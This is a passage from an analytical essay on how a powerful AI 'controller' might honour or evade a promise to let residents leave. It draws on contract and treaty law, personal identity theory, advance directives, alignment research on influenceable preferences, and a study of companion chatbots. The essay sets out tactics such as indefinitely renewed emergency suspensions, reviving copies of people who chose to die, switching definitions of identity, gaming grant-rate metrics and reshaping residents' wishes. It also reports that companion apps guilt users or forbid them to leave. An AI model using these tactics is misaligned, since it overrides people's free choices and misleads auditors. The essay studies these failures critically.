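This argument evidently troubled the majority. Hughes (1934) wrote to Justice Stone on 4 January that he proposed to add some paragraphs to the opinion in view of Sutherland's reasoning. These paragraphs begin by referring to a "growing appreciation of public needs". In the same part of the published opinion, Hughes rejects the idea that the great clauses of the Constitution must mean only what their framers would have understood them to mean in the conditions of their time.

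I think Sutherland had the better argument about the history, and his argument is even stronger when applied to exit. People ask for a promise of exit because they fear the controller will one day badly want them to stay. If the controller can suspend the promise by calling that desire an emergency, the promise won't protect them when they need it.

A suspension of exit would be hard to defend even on Hughes's reasoning. He stressed that most of the lenders were companies whose main concern was the safety of their investment, and that they were paid for the delay. Money cannot compensate a woman who wants to die, or to be out of the controller's reach, for two more years of what she wants to end. Minnesota was also not a party to the Blaisdells' mortgage, whereas a controller that suspends exit releases itself from its own promise.

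### When a release is justified

Changed circumstances do sometimes matter. Under the strict terms of their contract, the Blaisdells would have lost a house worth about $6,000 over a debt of $3,700, when hardly anyone could borrow. A rule that allows no relief in such cases is cruel, and people are unlikely to respect it for long.

Sutherland himself accepted that some contracts end when circumstances change. If a distiller agrees to deliver whisky and the state then bans its manufacture, the contract ends because both sides had assumed the trade would remain lawful. He cited a 1917 English case in which an employee's contract ended when the army called him up. In his view, the Blaisdells' mortgage was different because repaying it remained lawful and possible, and the state had merely postponed enforcement at the request of one side.

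This reasoning applies to some exit promises. Suppose the operators of a coastal ferry promise passengers that they may get off at any time, and their successors turn the ferry into a spacecraft without changing the rules. If a passenger demands to leave between two planets, opening the door for her would kill everyone aboard. The people who made the original bargain would not feel cheated if she had to wait for the next port. An epidemic might likewise justify stopping someone from moving to a healthy town, but it would not obviously justify stopping someone from leaving a digital world by ending her presence there, since she can't infect anyone.

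Changed circumstances can also be a reason to give people more than the words promise. Someone who left "permanently" at twenty might be starving outside three centuries later and beg to come back. A controller that turned her away because she had agreed to leave for good would follow the letter of the clause but treat her terribly.

In the ferry and epidemic cases, the obstacle is physical, visible to others, and temporary. Article 61 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* fits these cases because it lets a party suspend a treaty, but not end it, when performance is temporarily impossible.

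### Suspensions that do not end

Suspension is the most attractive option for a controller that wants to escape its promise without appearing to. Governments suspend their duties openly, and often for good reasons. Many human-rights treaties allow them to derogate from (set aside) some duties for as long as a public emergency lasts, but it is difficult to make sure that the emergency ends.

In the Danube case, the International Court of Justice held that a state of necessity, meaning a grave danger that excuses a state for not performing, never ends a treaty. The treaty may be dormant in the meantime, but the duty to perform it returns as soon as the necessity ends. Under Article 72 of the Convention, parties to a suspended treaty must not do anything that tends to obstruct its resumption. A controller that halted departures during an attack on its computers would therefore have to keep the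 equipment for departures in working order. Dismantling that equipment to save power would come close to abolishing the right to exit.

Someone has to apply these rules. A state that wants to be released from a treaty under the Convention must notify the other parties, give its reasons and normally allow at least three months for objections. If the parties cannot settle an objection within a further year, either side can take the dispute to a commission of five conciliators, whose report is not binding. Iceland faced a court with the power to decide the dispute only because it had agreed to this in 1961. Britain told the court that changed circumstances give a state only a right to ask for release and have an independent body decide any dispute. The judges did not need to decide whether this was true in general, because the 1961 agreement already gave them the power to decide the case.

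A controller that judges its own emergency faces none of these obstacles, and it can prolong a suspension without lying. Suppose it suspends exits for five years at a time, and each time there is a 98% chance that it finds a danger serious enough to justify another term. The suspension will then last an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.98) = 50 terms, or 250 years. If the chance of renewal is 90%, the average is ten terms, or 50 years. Each decision covers only five years and may be reasonable on its own. Elected governments also find it hard to stop extending delays, as Canada has shown by repeatedly postponing assisted dying for people whose only illness is mental.

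The controller may add that the residents agreed to the first suspension. Czechoslovakia made a similar argument. After Hungary abandoned the joint works, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube through its own territory and maintained that Hungary had essentially accepted this in 1977. The Court answered that Hungary had accepted a diversion only as part of a joint project whose benefits both would share. Likewise, residents who agree to a one-year pause during an attack have agreed only to that pause, not to later measures the controller bases on it.

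Minnesota's legislators wrote an end date of 1 May 1935 into the law before they knew how long the Depression would last, so the lender knew how many months were left. The woman in the thousandth year has no such date, so the controller could hold her for as long as it exists by never declaring the emergency over.

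## Redefining who leaves and what counts as leaving

A controller can grant a person's request to leave the same day, record that she has left, and still keep her, if it also decides who counts as that person and what counts as leaving.

Suppose a resident named Marta, who lives in an ordinary human body, asks to die, and the controller agrees. It scans her brain as she dies and a week later starts a copy of her mind on its computers. The copy remembers Marta's childhood, her marriage and her decision to die, and it is dismayed to find itself awake. Whether Marta has left seems to depend on whether the copy is Marta.

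This is a problem of personal identity, the question of what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* calls it "literally a question of life and death", because the answer determines which changes a person can survive. Similarity does not settle the question. Two new coins may be exactly alike and still be two coins, and a woman of eighty may be the same person as the girl she was at six despite having little in common with her.

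### Three accounts of survival

According to animalism, a bodily account of personal identity, a person is a living human animal and lasts as long as that animal lives. This fits ordinary talk about birth, coma and death, but it has trouble with some real cases. Madden's *Personal Identity and the Self* discusses conjoined twins and patients in whom surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. In these cases it is hard to match each thinker with one animal. Marta's case is easier. On this view, she died with her body, and the copy is a new person, a few minutes old when it wakes, who remembers someone else's life. So the controller has kept its promise to Marta, and the copy has never asked to leave.

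On a psychological account of identity, memory, intention and character make someone the same person from one day to the next. Derek Parfit worked out the best-known version in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a machine that records every cell of a traveller's body on Earth, destroys the body and builds an exact replica on Mars. If overlapping chains of memory and character connect the traveller with the replica, and with nobody else, the traveller has arrived on this account. By the same reasoning, Marta never left, because she only lost a week and woke up.

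Parfit also argued that identity is not what matters in survival. If the machine built two replicas of the traveller, he could not be both, since they are two people, yet each would continue his life as fully as a single replica would. Parfit therefore thought that dying while a replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. For Marta, who wanted her life to end, this means that having a copy live on may be about as bad as never having died, even if the copy is strictly someone else.

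Robert Nozick proposed a third account in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). A later person is you if they grew out of you and resemble you closely enough, and more closely than anyone else does. Nozick illustrated this with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria. Suppose three of its twenty members reach Istanbul, keep meeting there and hear that all the others have died. They now seem to be the Vienna Circle. Then they learn that nine other members have been meeting in America. The American group has a better claim to be the Circle, although nothing about the meetings in Istanbul has changed.

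Nozick called this the closest continuer view. *The Closest Continuer View Revisited* (Slors, 2004) notes that on this view a person cannot split in two. If two continuers are equally close, neither is the original. So if the controller starts one copy of Marta, the copy is Marta and she has not left, but if it starts two identical copies at once, neither is Marta and she has left. The controller could therefore complete her departure by starting a second copy, though both copies would remember wanting to die.

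| Account | Has Marta left? | What the controller can tell a copy that asks to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily | Yes | You are a new person and have to make a request of your own |
| Psychological | No | You are Marta, and we have already carried out your request |
| Closest continuer | No if there is one copy, yes if there are two equally close ones | Who you are depends on how many copies we are running |

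### Switching accounts

The model clause does not define what makes someone the same person, so the controller can use a different definition for each question. When Marta's daughter asks whether it honored her mother's request, the controller replies that her mother's body is dead, but when she asks for her inheritance, it says that her mother is alive and still owns the house.

The copy asks why it exists, since it chose to die. The controller answers that Marta made that choice, and that newcomers may apply after five years' residence. Five years later the copy applies, the controller lets it die, and another copy wakes up. Twenty rounds take a hundred years. An auditor would find twenty requests, twenty departures and no refusals, even though for almost the whole century somebody who remembers being Marta has wanted to leave. If the controller no longer wants to grant these requests,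 it can switch to the psychological account and rule that Marta used up her right the first time.

The controller can also choose which scan of Marta to start. If it uses one from thirty years before her death, the copy will have no wish to die. The controller can then announce that Marta has come back and changed her mind.

One can honestly defend using more than one account of personal identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, personal identity is not a single problem but a range of questions that are loosely connected at best. A legal system might reasonably let property pass when a body dies and still allow a copy to keep Marta's promises to her friends. But a controller with good reasons for such a scheme could have announced it before anyone asked to leave. Marta's controller chooses its account after seeing which one will keep her, much as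 a state can influence a vote on secession by deciding who counts as a voter.

Making the controller stick to one account would not solve the problem either. A controller that applied the bodily account faithfully could still run its twenty copies, because each would count as a new person who had not yet served five years. One that applied the psychological account faithfully would have to admit that Marta never left, which would at least expose the breach. The closest continuer view is the most awkward because it makes her departure depend on how many copies exist, which only the controller can change. But Nozick thought a person's own view of what matters most could help settle who continues her, which would favour Marta if the controller accepted her view over its own.

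The people who bargained for the clause would not have needed a theory of identity to object. If somebody wakes up with Marta's memories and her wish to leave, but cannot leave, the controller has recreated the situation the bargainers feared, whether or not that person is Marta.

### Past wishes and present people

A controller can raise doubts about who is asking to leave without making copies. Over several centuries, a resident may lose her early memories and change her values, and she may have left written instructions long ago for what others should do if that happened. People already write such instructions, called advance directives, mostly to say what medical treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin and law professor Rebecca Dresser disagreed about how far these directives should bind doctors once the writer has dementia.

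Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, argues that we should respect choices that seem bad for the person making them because autonomy lets people shape their lives according to their own values. He rejects the explanation that people generally know their own interests best, since we also let people act against what they themselves consider their interests. Many smokers would prefer not to smoke, and a patient may refuse treatment he needs so that others can have it. Autonomy, as Dworkin understands it, requires a general capacity to see particular decisions as part of a whole life, which he thinks people with serious dementia have lost. In his view, they keep a right to have others act in their best interests but no longer have a right to decide against those interests.

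Their earlier selves did have the capacity, and Dworkin argues that decisions made then still count. His example is a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions and later, when he will die without one, pleads for it. If he is competent when he pleads, the doctors should give him the blood, because he has made a new decision. But if the accident that made the transfusion necessary has also deranged him, and he will be appalled by the transfusion when he recovers his senses, Dworkin thinks the doctors would violate his autonomy by giving it. The cases differ because only the competent man changed his mind while he was still in charge of his life. Regret does not explain the difference, since Dworkin would give the competent man blood even if he were sure to regret it the next day.

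Dworkin calls this precedent autonomy and admits that it has "austere consequences". Respecting a patient's autonomy can require doctors to deny him care he is pleading for, though Dworkin allows that there may be other good reasons, such as humanity, to give it anyway. He also insists that the patient must have actually decided beforehand about the circumstances he is now in. When relatives say that he would never have wanted to live like this, they are offering evidence about his best interests, not reporting an exercise of his autonomy.

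In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin applied the argument to Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he had ever known. She painted the same picture every day and read her mystery novel in no particular order. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that, years earlier, she had signed a directive refusing lifesaving treatment if she developed dementia. On his principles, her autonomy would require others to follow the directive.

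Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, others should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death. One of her arguments, as a BMJ blog post explains it, is that dementia might break the continuity of identity between the woman who signed the directive and the woman who is now ill, and one person's wishes cannot determine what happens to another. According to the post, most scholars who disagreed with Dresser denied that dementia destroys identity, but almost all of them seemed to accept that directives would lose their moral force if it did. Dworkin, one of these scholars, believes identity survives even the most serious dementia, and he writes that if he is wrong, he would have to give up many of his conclusions.

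Dresser's case for limiting directives holds even if Margo is the same person throughout. In slides on *Advance Care Planning*, she gives three reasons: barriers to informed choice, people's poor ability to predict what life with dementia would be like, and possible harm to those who have it. Dresser (2018), in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, adds a duty to safeguard people living with disabilities. Buccafurni (2004), in *Advance Directives and the Problem of Personal Identity*, likewise argues that honoring a directive is morally questionable whether or not identity survives.

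In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska disputes a different claim of Dworkin's, that patients with dementia can no longer form values or exercise autonomy. If she is right, doctors should respect some of these patients' present preferences as their own decisions, and not treat them only as clues to what would make the patients comfortable.

### The Dutch ruling of 2020

Dutch courts had to decide a real case of this kind. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, describe the patient, a former teacher they call Mrs. Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. When doctors diagnosed her with the disease in 2012, she signed a directive asking for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was "still passably conscious".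 In 2015 she changed the directive to ask for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right".

Mrs. Cornel probably changed the wording because a geriatrician had told her that the Royal Dutch Medical Association then required patients to confirm the wish before a doctor acted on it. But taken literally, the new words required her to make a judgment she would be unable to make in exactly the condition she feared. The Dutch Supreme Court's *Procurator General of the Supreme Court brings appeal in cassation* acknowledges that the association's position was also stricter than the statute. So although the association could not change the law, it had still influenced how a patient worded her request under it.

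Mrs. Cornel entered a nursing home in March 2016, against her expressed will. She was usually anxious, angry or in despair, and she often said that she wanted to die. But her doctor asked three times whether she wanted help to die, and she never said yes. Once she replied that this would be going too far. The doctor consulted two independent physicians, the family and the nursing staff. All agreed that Mrs. Cornel was suffering unbearably, that she was no longer competent and that her case met the conditions in her directive. The doctor then ended her life without telling her beforehand.

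The doctor's prosecution was the first of its kind since the Dutch euthanasia law took effect in 2002, and a district court acquitted her in 2019. The case then went to the Supreme Court through "cassation in the interest of the law", a procedure used to clarify the law without further consequences for the physician (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2020, *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor*).

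The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the acquittal that April. It held that a doctor may act on an earlier written request from a patient with advanced dementia, subject to several conditions:

- The request must specifically ask for the patient's life to end in a situation where dementia prevents her from expressing her will.
- The patient must be suffering unbearably, with no prospect of improvement.
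- There is reason for the doctor to consult two independent physicians beforehand, instead of one.
- The doctor must interpret the request by its wording and by other circumstances that show what the patient intended.

A doctor may be unable to grant even a clear request if the patient's behaviour or words show that her condition is not the one she described. This might apply to a cheerful patient who had written that she dreaded misery.

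A medical disciplinary tribunal had given the doctor a warning, holding that Mrs. Cornel's directive could not be interpreted. The Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) reports that the judges found this holding wrong and set the decision aside. They used Mrs. Cornel's intentions to give effect to her badly worded request, which is the opposite of honoring a right in form while defeating it in substance.

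The ruling does not make such deaths routine. Medical Xpress (2020) reports fewer than 20 euthanasia cases involving advanced dementia between 2002 and the 2019 trial. Unease also remains about ending the life of someone who does not know what is happening. Wijsbek and Nys agree that asking Mrs. Cornel to confirm her request made no sense, because she could not understand the question, but they sympathise with people who find the doctor's act reprehensible.

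On identity, they distinguish the person from the human being. They think Mrs. Cornel was no longer the same person by Parfit's standard, and perhaps no longer a person at all, but was still the same individual by a biological standard. They prefer the biological standard because otherwise a human being could cease to exist before dying, and a new one would appear whenever someone developed severe dementia. On their view, her directive concerned the same individual who later lived in the nursing home.

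Wijsbek and Nys also discuss an objection from Emily Walsh, who argues that people cannot know in advance what living with dementia will be like and may find it better than they feared. People who come to need a wheelchair, for example, often revise their first judgment. Wijsbek and Nys answer that someone with severe dementia can no longer evaluate her situation and so cannot revise her judgment of it. They quote the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, who says that a person with dementia has only lost sight of her values, unlike the apostle Paul, who revoked the values he had held as Saul, the persecutor of Christians.

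### How either principle can block an exit

Tomas is a hypothetical resident under a controller that prefers people to stay. He wrote at ninety that he wanted to leave if he ever forgot his children. At seven hundred he has forgotten them and can no longer understand the question of whether to go, but he enjoys his garden. The controller keeps him there, citing Dresser to argue that he may be a different person from the one who signed the request and that his present interests come first in any case.

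At thirty, Ingrid wrote that she loved being alive, and that if she ever asked to die, everyone should treat it as a passing illness. At seven hundred she asks to die. The controller keeps her alive too, this time citing Dworkin. It says she made a decision about the shape of her whole life while she was fully herself, and that respecting her autonomy means holding her to it.

The controller has misused Dworkin. Precedent autonomy applies to people who have lost the capacity to direct their lives, and Ingrid hasn't lost it. She resembles Paul more than Mrs. Cornel, because she has thought about her old values and given them up. However, Dworkin also suggests that a patient may "perhaps" have lost the capacity for autonomy if his choices are radically discontinuous with the values of his previous life. He was writing about people who already had dementia, but a controller could apply the remark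 to anyone. Ingrid's wish to die, after centuries of wanting to live, would then itself count as evidence that she cannot decide.

Its treatment of Tomas is harder to fault. Many people would hesitate to end a contented man's life because of something he wrote six centuries earlier, and the Dutch judges would not have allowed a doctor to do it, since he is not suffering. The two cases look suspicious only when compared, because the controller let the later self prevail in Tomas's case and the earlier self in Ingrid's. If it followed Dworkin properly, it would take Tomas's directive seriously and let Ingrid decide for herself. Dresser's view might justify keeping Tomas alive, but nothing in her concern for patients who can't speak for their earlier selves would justify overruling Ingrid.

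The words "at any time" and "their own free decision" settle Ingrid's case in her favour, because she is deciding now. They leave Tomas's case less clear, because he last decided freely about leaving when he was ninety. The bargainers may have wanted such decisions to last, or may have feared being bound by them. The controller could easily have asked them, and recorded the answer before it knew which residents would want to go.

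### Departures that do not end

A controller can also redefine leaving without redefining who the person is. It can move her to another district it governs, or pause her, and count that as leaving.

A person who is unsure, or in a crisis that may pass, might welcome suspension as a rest she can undo, and offering it to her would be kind. But a paused mind is still on the controller's computers, and only the controller can decide whether to wake it. Suppose it wakes the woman for one day every hundred years to ask whether she still wants to go. Over a thousand years, she experiences ten days in a row, and on each day the controller asks her the same question and then does not do what she says.

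A controller can also deny that something has ended by calling it paused. In Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, an AI has shut down and stored hundreds of worlds with alien life because the aliens might one day threaten humans. Its creator, Lawrence, explains that these worlds are "simply inactive". Caroline asks how likely they are to become active again. "Not much," he admits, and she answers, "Then they're dead." Lawrence is judging the worlds by whether they could be restarted, and Caroline by whether they are likely to be. A controller could use whichever standard suited it, calling a suspended woman gone when someone asks whether it kept its promise and alive when someone asks whether it lets people die.

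The novel is most useful as a thought experiment about restoration. Prime Intellect follows laws that require it to protect humans from harm and to obey them. It has abolished death and will satisfy almost any wish. Caroline, who is 690 years old and hates this arrangement, belongs to a group who die for sport. Before each death she makes a contract telling Prime Intellect not to interfere for a fixed time. But at the moment she dies, its duty to protect her overrides the contract and it restores her immediately, so she has died many times without ever leaving.

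Caroline once came close to dying permanently, when an illness did damage that Prime Intellect could not repair directly. The machine took 56 hours to work out how to put her back together, and Williams describes her as the only person among trillions who has ever really been dead. She is still free to die as often as she likes, but the machine learned from that death how to make sure that none lasts.

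A controller could treat the model clause the same way. If "leave permanently" means that a person's body dies and never revives, the controller can keep the promise and still give her another body. If it means that her mind stops, the controller can let it stop for a second. The bargainers added "permanently" to prevent this, but the word only helps if it applies to her freedom from the controller rather than to the death of a particular body.

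Prime Intellect also has trouble interpreting "any person". Many residents have turned themselves into animals or given up bodies, so it can no longer recognise humans by their anatomy. Lawrence thinks it now counts something as human if it began in a human body and still has desires for the machine to satisfy. Caroline objects that this is circular, because the laws require the machine to serve humans and it now defines humans as those it serves. A controller with such a definition might decide that someone who wants nothing more from it is no longer a person, and so no longer has a right to leave.

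In the story, Caroline uses the vagueness to her advantage. Lawrence can display a number that compares the harm of undoing the new world with the harm of keeping it, and when it falls below one, Prime Intellect must act. The number starts at 4.6. Caroline tells the machine that she has not considered herself human since the change, and the number falls to 3.8. She argues that everyone will eventually fall into a state of endless artificial pleasure and stop being human, so the change will cause more deaths than it prevented. The number drops to about 1.1. Lawrence then says he agrees with her and asks the machine to put him into that state too, and the number falls to 0.999.

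The argument works, but it brings down the whole system, with everyone in it. Williams invented both the machine and the numbers, so the scene isn't evidence of what a real AI would do. It does point to a risk that a controller might overlook. If a definition is vague enough to keep one resident in, another resident may be able to use it to argue everyone out.

### Simulations of the dead

Some companies sell chatbots that imitate dead people, using the messages and recordings they left behind. Such a program can reproduce a woman's turns of phrase well enough to comfort or upset her family. The three accounts give no reason to think she has survived in it. Her body is dead, and the program's answers resemble her memories without continuing them. Nozick's view gives no such reason either, because it requires even the closest continuer to be close enough.

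Such simulations might be useful to a controller because they are not the person. A controller could let a popular teacher die, keep no scan, and then run an imitation of him that goes on teaching. His students may be glad of it, but if the controller keeps the substitution secret, they will not know that he wanted to leave or that anyone can. The imitation might even tell them that he is happy to have stayed. The clause let the teacher leave, but it has become less useful to his students because they no longer hear of anyone using it.

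The distinction between an imitation and a copy may also become less clear. The messages someone leaves today cover a small part of a life. A controller that has recorded a resident's every word and movement for eight hundred years could build a far more detailed imitation, perhaps including her wish to leave, and still truthfully say that it had deleted every scan of her brain. Someone who wants to be sure that nothing like her will wake up again therefore also needs a promise about those records and what the controller may build from them.

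Many people might not mind being imitated after they die. Someone who wants to die because she has had enough may be happy for her grandchildren to talk to an imitation of her, just as people today leave letters and photographs. If she agrees to the imitation, the controller has not undermined her right to exit by making it, but without her agreement, even a harmless imitation uses her voice after she has asked to be gone.

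### The copy's right to live

The controller can reasonably reply that Marta's copy, once awake, is a mind with interests of its own. On the bodily account it is a new person, and deleting it because Marta wanted to die would mean killing one person to satisfy another. Dresser's argument is stronger here than in cases of dementia, because Marta's body and the copy's computer are clearly two different things. If the copy is glad to be alive, deleting it would be terrible.

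This is right about a copy that is running and wants to continue, even if Marta forbade copies. She could refuse to let the controller make one, but she had no right to have it killed once it was running.

The argument is much weaker for a scan that the controller has never started. The scan has had no experiences and wants nothing. The controller does not seem to owe it a chance at life, any more than it owes one to the billions of other minds it could create but has not. Deleting the scan would spare Marta what she feared and take nothing from anyone who exists. So the copy's interests give the controller no reason to make or start a copy. They begin to count only after the controller has done what Marta asked it not to do, and it can hardly use a problem it caused as an excuse. If it has already started a copy, it should let the copy live and still answer for breaking its promise to Marta.

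If the copy is enough of a person to have a right to live, the clause promises it an exit too. The controller would owe it a review that takes its wish to leave seriously, including help if the wish comes from the shock of waking up in such circumstances. The copy in Marta's story remembers her reasons and shares them. If its wish also proves to be settled, the controller cannot keep it on the ground that it has a right to live, because that right belongs to the copy, which is asking to go.

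## Shaping the wish to leave

The model clause protects people who decide to leave. If nobody ever decides to, the controller has nothing to hinder and nobody to penalize.

Suppose inspectors score a controller on the share of exit requests it grants. In one year 100 residents ask to leave and it lets 90 go, so it scores 90%. The following year it makes sure only one resident asks, and it lets her go at once. Its score rises to 100%, although the number of people leaving has fallen from 90 to one. It also no longer faces appeals or complaints.

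A good controller could produce the same figures. Perhaps the other 99 had been lonely or in pain, and it found them company or treatment. Scoring the controller on the number of departures would be more dangerous, because the controller could then raise its score by making residents miserable, or by encouraging people in a crisis to die when they needed help. Any score that depends on what people ask for gives the controller a reason to influence those requests.

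### Adaptive preferences

The philosopher Jon Elster gave the best-known account of how people's wishes adjust to their circumstances in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The title comes from the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls such a preference adaptive. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, through a process he neither chooses nor notices. The term doesn't cover a Stoic who deliberately trains herself to want only what she can have, or a person who tries both town and country life and finds that she prefers the country.

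Elster criticized utilitarianism, which judges a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If the fox thinks the grapes are sour, a utilitarian has no reason to give him any. A controller could similarly defend an empty exit office by saying that no one wants to leave. But residents who have watched a neighbour wait forty years for a decision may have concluded that they never really wanted to go.

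Elster also suggested a way to rule out adaptation. If someone is free both to do something and not to do it, a lack of alternatives cannot explain why she wants to do it. So one could open the exit, make it quick, and see whether the wish to leave comes back. This is a good check for resignation, but it works less well against deliberate influence, which Elster treated separately. He doubted that rulers could plant chosen desires in their subjects, and thought that oppressed people mostly resign themselves without help. A controller that talks to every resident every day, and may run their minds on its own computers, could have the power those rulers lacked, and could change what people want before it opens the exit.

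### When people's preferences judge the controller

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics of this problem. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent repeatedly observes the state of the world, acts, and receives a reward. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected total reward. In the usual version, one fixed reward function scores every action.

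Their version adds a variable, θ, for the person's "cognitive state", which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change θ. The same action may therefore get a bad score from the person as she is today and a good one from the person she becomes. Suppose the agent maximises the sum of her ratings, each made by her at the time:

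R(θ₀) + R(θ₁) + R(θ₂) + …

In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob objects at first and scores being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores being shown more at +100. If the system plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is always to convert him.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that a resident named Nadia wants to leave. If the controller lets her go, it gets 0 from then on. If it keeps her and works to change her mind, she rates it −100 in the first year and +100 in every later year. The controller breaks even after two years and has a total of 4,800 after fifty.

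Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states and no way back from the second. If the best long-run average reward in the second state exceeds the best in the first by any margin, changing the person is the best policy for an agent that plans far enough ahead. This is a danger to people under a controller that lasts for millennia. If winning someone over gives up 1,000 units of reward and then gains 2 a year, it takes 500 years to make up the loss. No human ruler would plan that far ahead, but such a controller might.

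Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help. A system that considers only its next reward will not undertake a long campaign to influence the user, but it may still use clickbait, because the user's disappointment comes later.

The agent could instead follow the preferences of some other version of the person. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such objectives, and each has a counterpart for exit.

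| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong for someone who may want to leave |
|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | The controller changes her mind early and collects her approval afterwards |
| Hers at the end | Anything that leaves her content at the end counts as a success |
| Hers at the start | If she arrived wanting to stay, the controller holds her to that |
| Those she would have developed without the controller | The controller gets no credit for helping her to a better view, and may still influence her |
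| Hers at each moment, with all influence on them forbidden | The controller can do very little, even to help |
| Hers now, ignoring everything later | Quick tricks at the door still pay |
| Those that somebody has picked as correct | Whoever picks them decides whether she should want to leave |
| All those she could come to have, each of which must do at least as well as if the controller did nothing | Often the controller may only do nothing |

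An agent with the third objective can still change a person's later preferences, even though it ignores them and so seems to have no reason to change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, although poetry would not make him happy. An assistant that serves his original ambition urges him to become one. He does and hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him. Someone who entered a digital world wanting to live forever might be in Derek's position after six centuries.

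The last objective is the most cautious. It allows a policy only if every version of Nadia that could come to exist likes the policy at least as much as doing nothing. If her mind runs on the controller's computers, doing nothing presumably means that she keeps running. The controller could create a contented Nadia who would rather stay, so the objective forbids letting the actual Nadia go. It also forbids changing her mind, because the actual Nadia objects to that. The odd result is that she has to stay even though she still wants to leave.

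Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either tend to cause influence that people would not want or are too cautious to be practical. They remain fairly hopeful because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do so.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as having layers: passing wants, practical goals, a sense of identity, and values. A controller could leave Nadia's complaints about her life untouched and still teach her that only disloyal people leave. Kanwal and Tran would allow influence if, among other things, the person endorses it on reflection and it has a sound basis in knowledge. The first requirement doesn't settle whether Nadia must endorse the influence as she was before it or as she is after it.

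*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves from single users to whole populations, including how their members are connected. These connections matter for exit because the idea of leaving often comes from someone else. If the controller talks a few well-connected residents out of leaving, many others may never consider it.

### Removing the incentive

The controller would have less reason to try to change Nadia's mind if it gained nothing by succeeding. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a way to train agents that lack this kind of incentive. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example, and Nadia's wish to leave surely is.

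Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants an ice-cream cone. If it takes the long path, the cone melts and is worth 1. If it takes the short path, the cone is worth 10, but a man is standing in the way. An ordinary agent pushes him into the river and takes the short path. They train their agent to score each plan as if the man would stay on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing him then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. The objective is "path-specific" because it counts only those effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through the delicate part of the world.

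A controller trained this way would score its plans for Nadia as if she still wanted to leave. Keeping her would earn −100 in each of the fifty years, or −5,000 in total, and letting her go would earn 0, so the controller would let her go.

However, the method removes only the motive. If the man falls into the river by accident, the agent still takes the short path. An agent can also change people without trying to. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommendation service, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. Their agents changed users' tastes more slowly than an ordinary agent did, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method makes people safe only if side effects are unlikely to do harm, which is hard to believe when a controller runs the schools, the news and the entertainment. Such a controller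 might produce residents who never think of leaving simply by giving them what they enjoy.

The agent must also estimate what the person would have wanted if the agent had acted in some default way. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single step, experiments cannot establish this without further assumptions. After a thousand years under one controller, everyone's wishes have developed under its influence, so there is no uninfluenced group to compare them with. Freezing people's initial preferences avoids this problem but brings back the problem with the third objective in the table.

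### What companion apps do when people say goodbye

These models show what an agent could gain by changing people. Companion apps, chatbots that people use as friends, confidants or romantic partners, provide evidence about real products. Many earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they profit when users stay.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that people say goodbye to chatbots in about 11% to 23% of conversations, depending on the service, and more often in long ones. The researchers then tested 200 farewells on each of six popular apps. For each one, GPT-4o wrote the user's side of four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list, and two coders classified the app's reply.

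The coders classified 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps as manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a mental health app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced none. Including it brings the rate for all 1,200 farewells to about 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In about one in eight manipulative replies, the chatbot wrote as if it were physically holding the user back or could refuse permission to go.

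De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work in three online experiments with more than 3,300 US adults in all. In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a chatbot named Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with a plain farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read similar exchanges from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

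| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say before the user goes | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and forbids leaving | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay because it needs them | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

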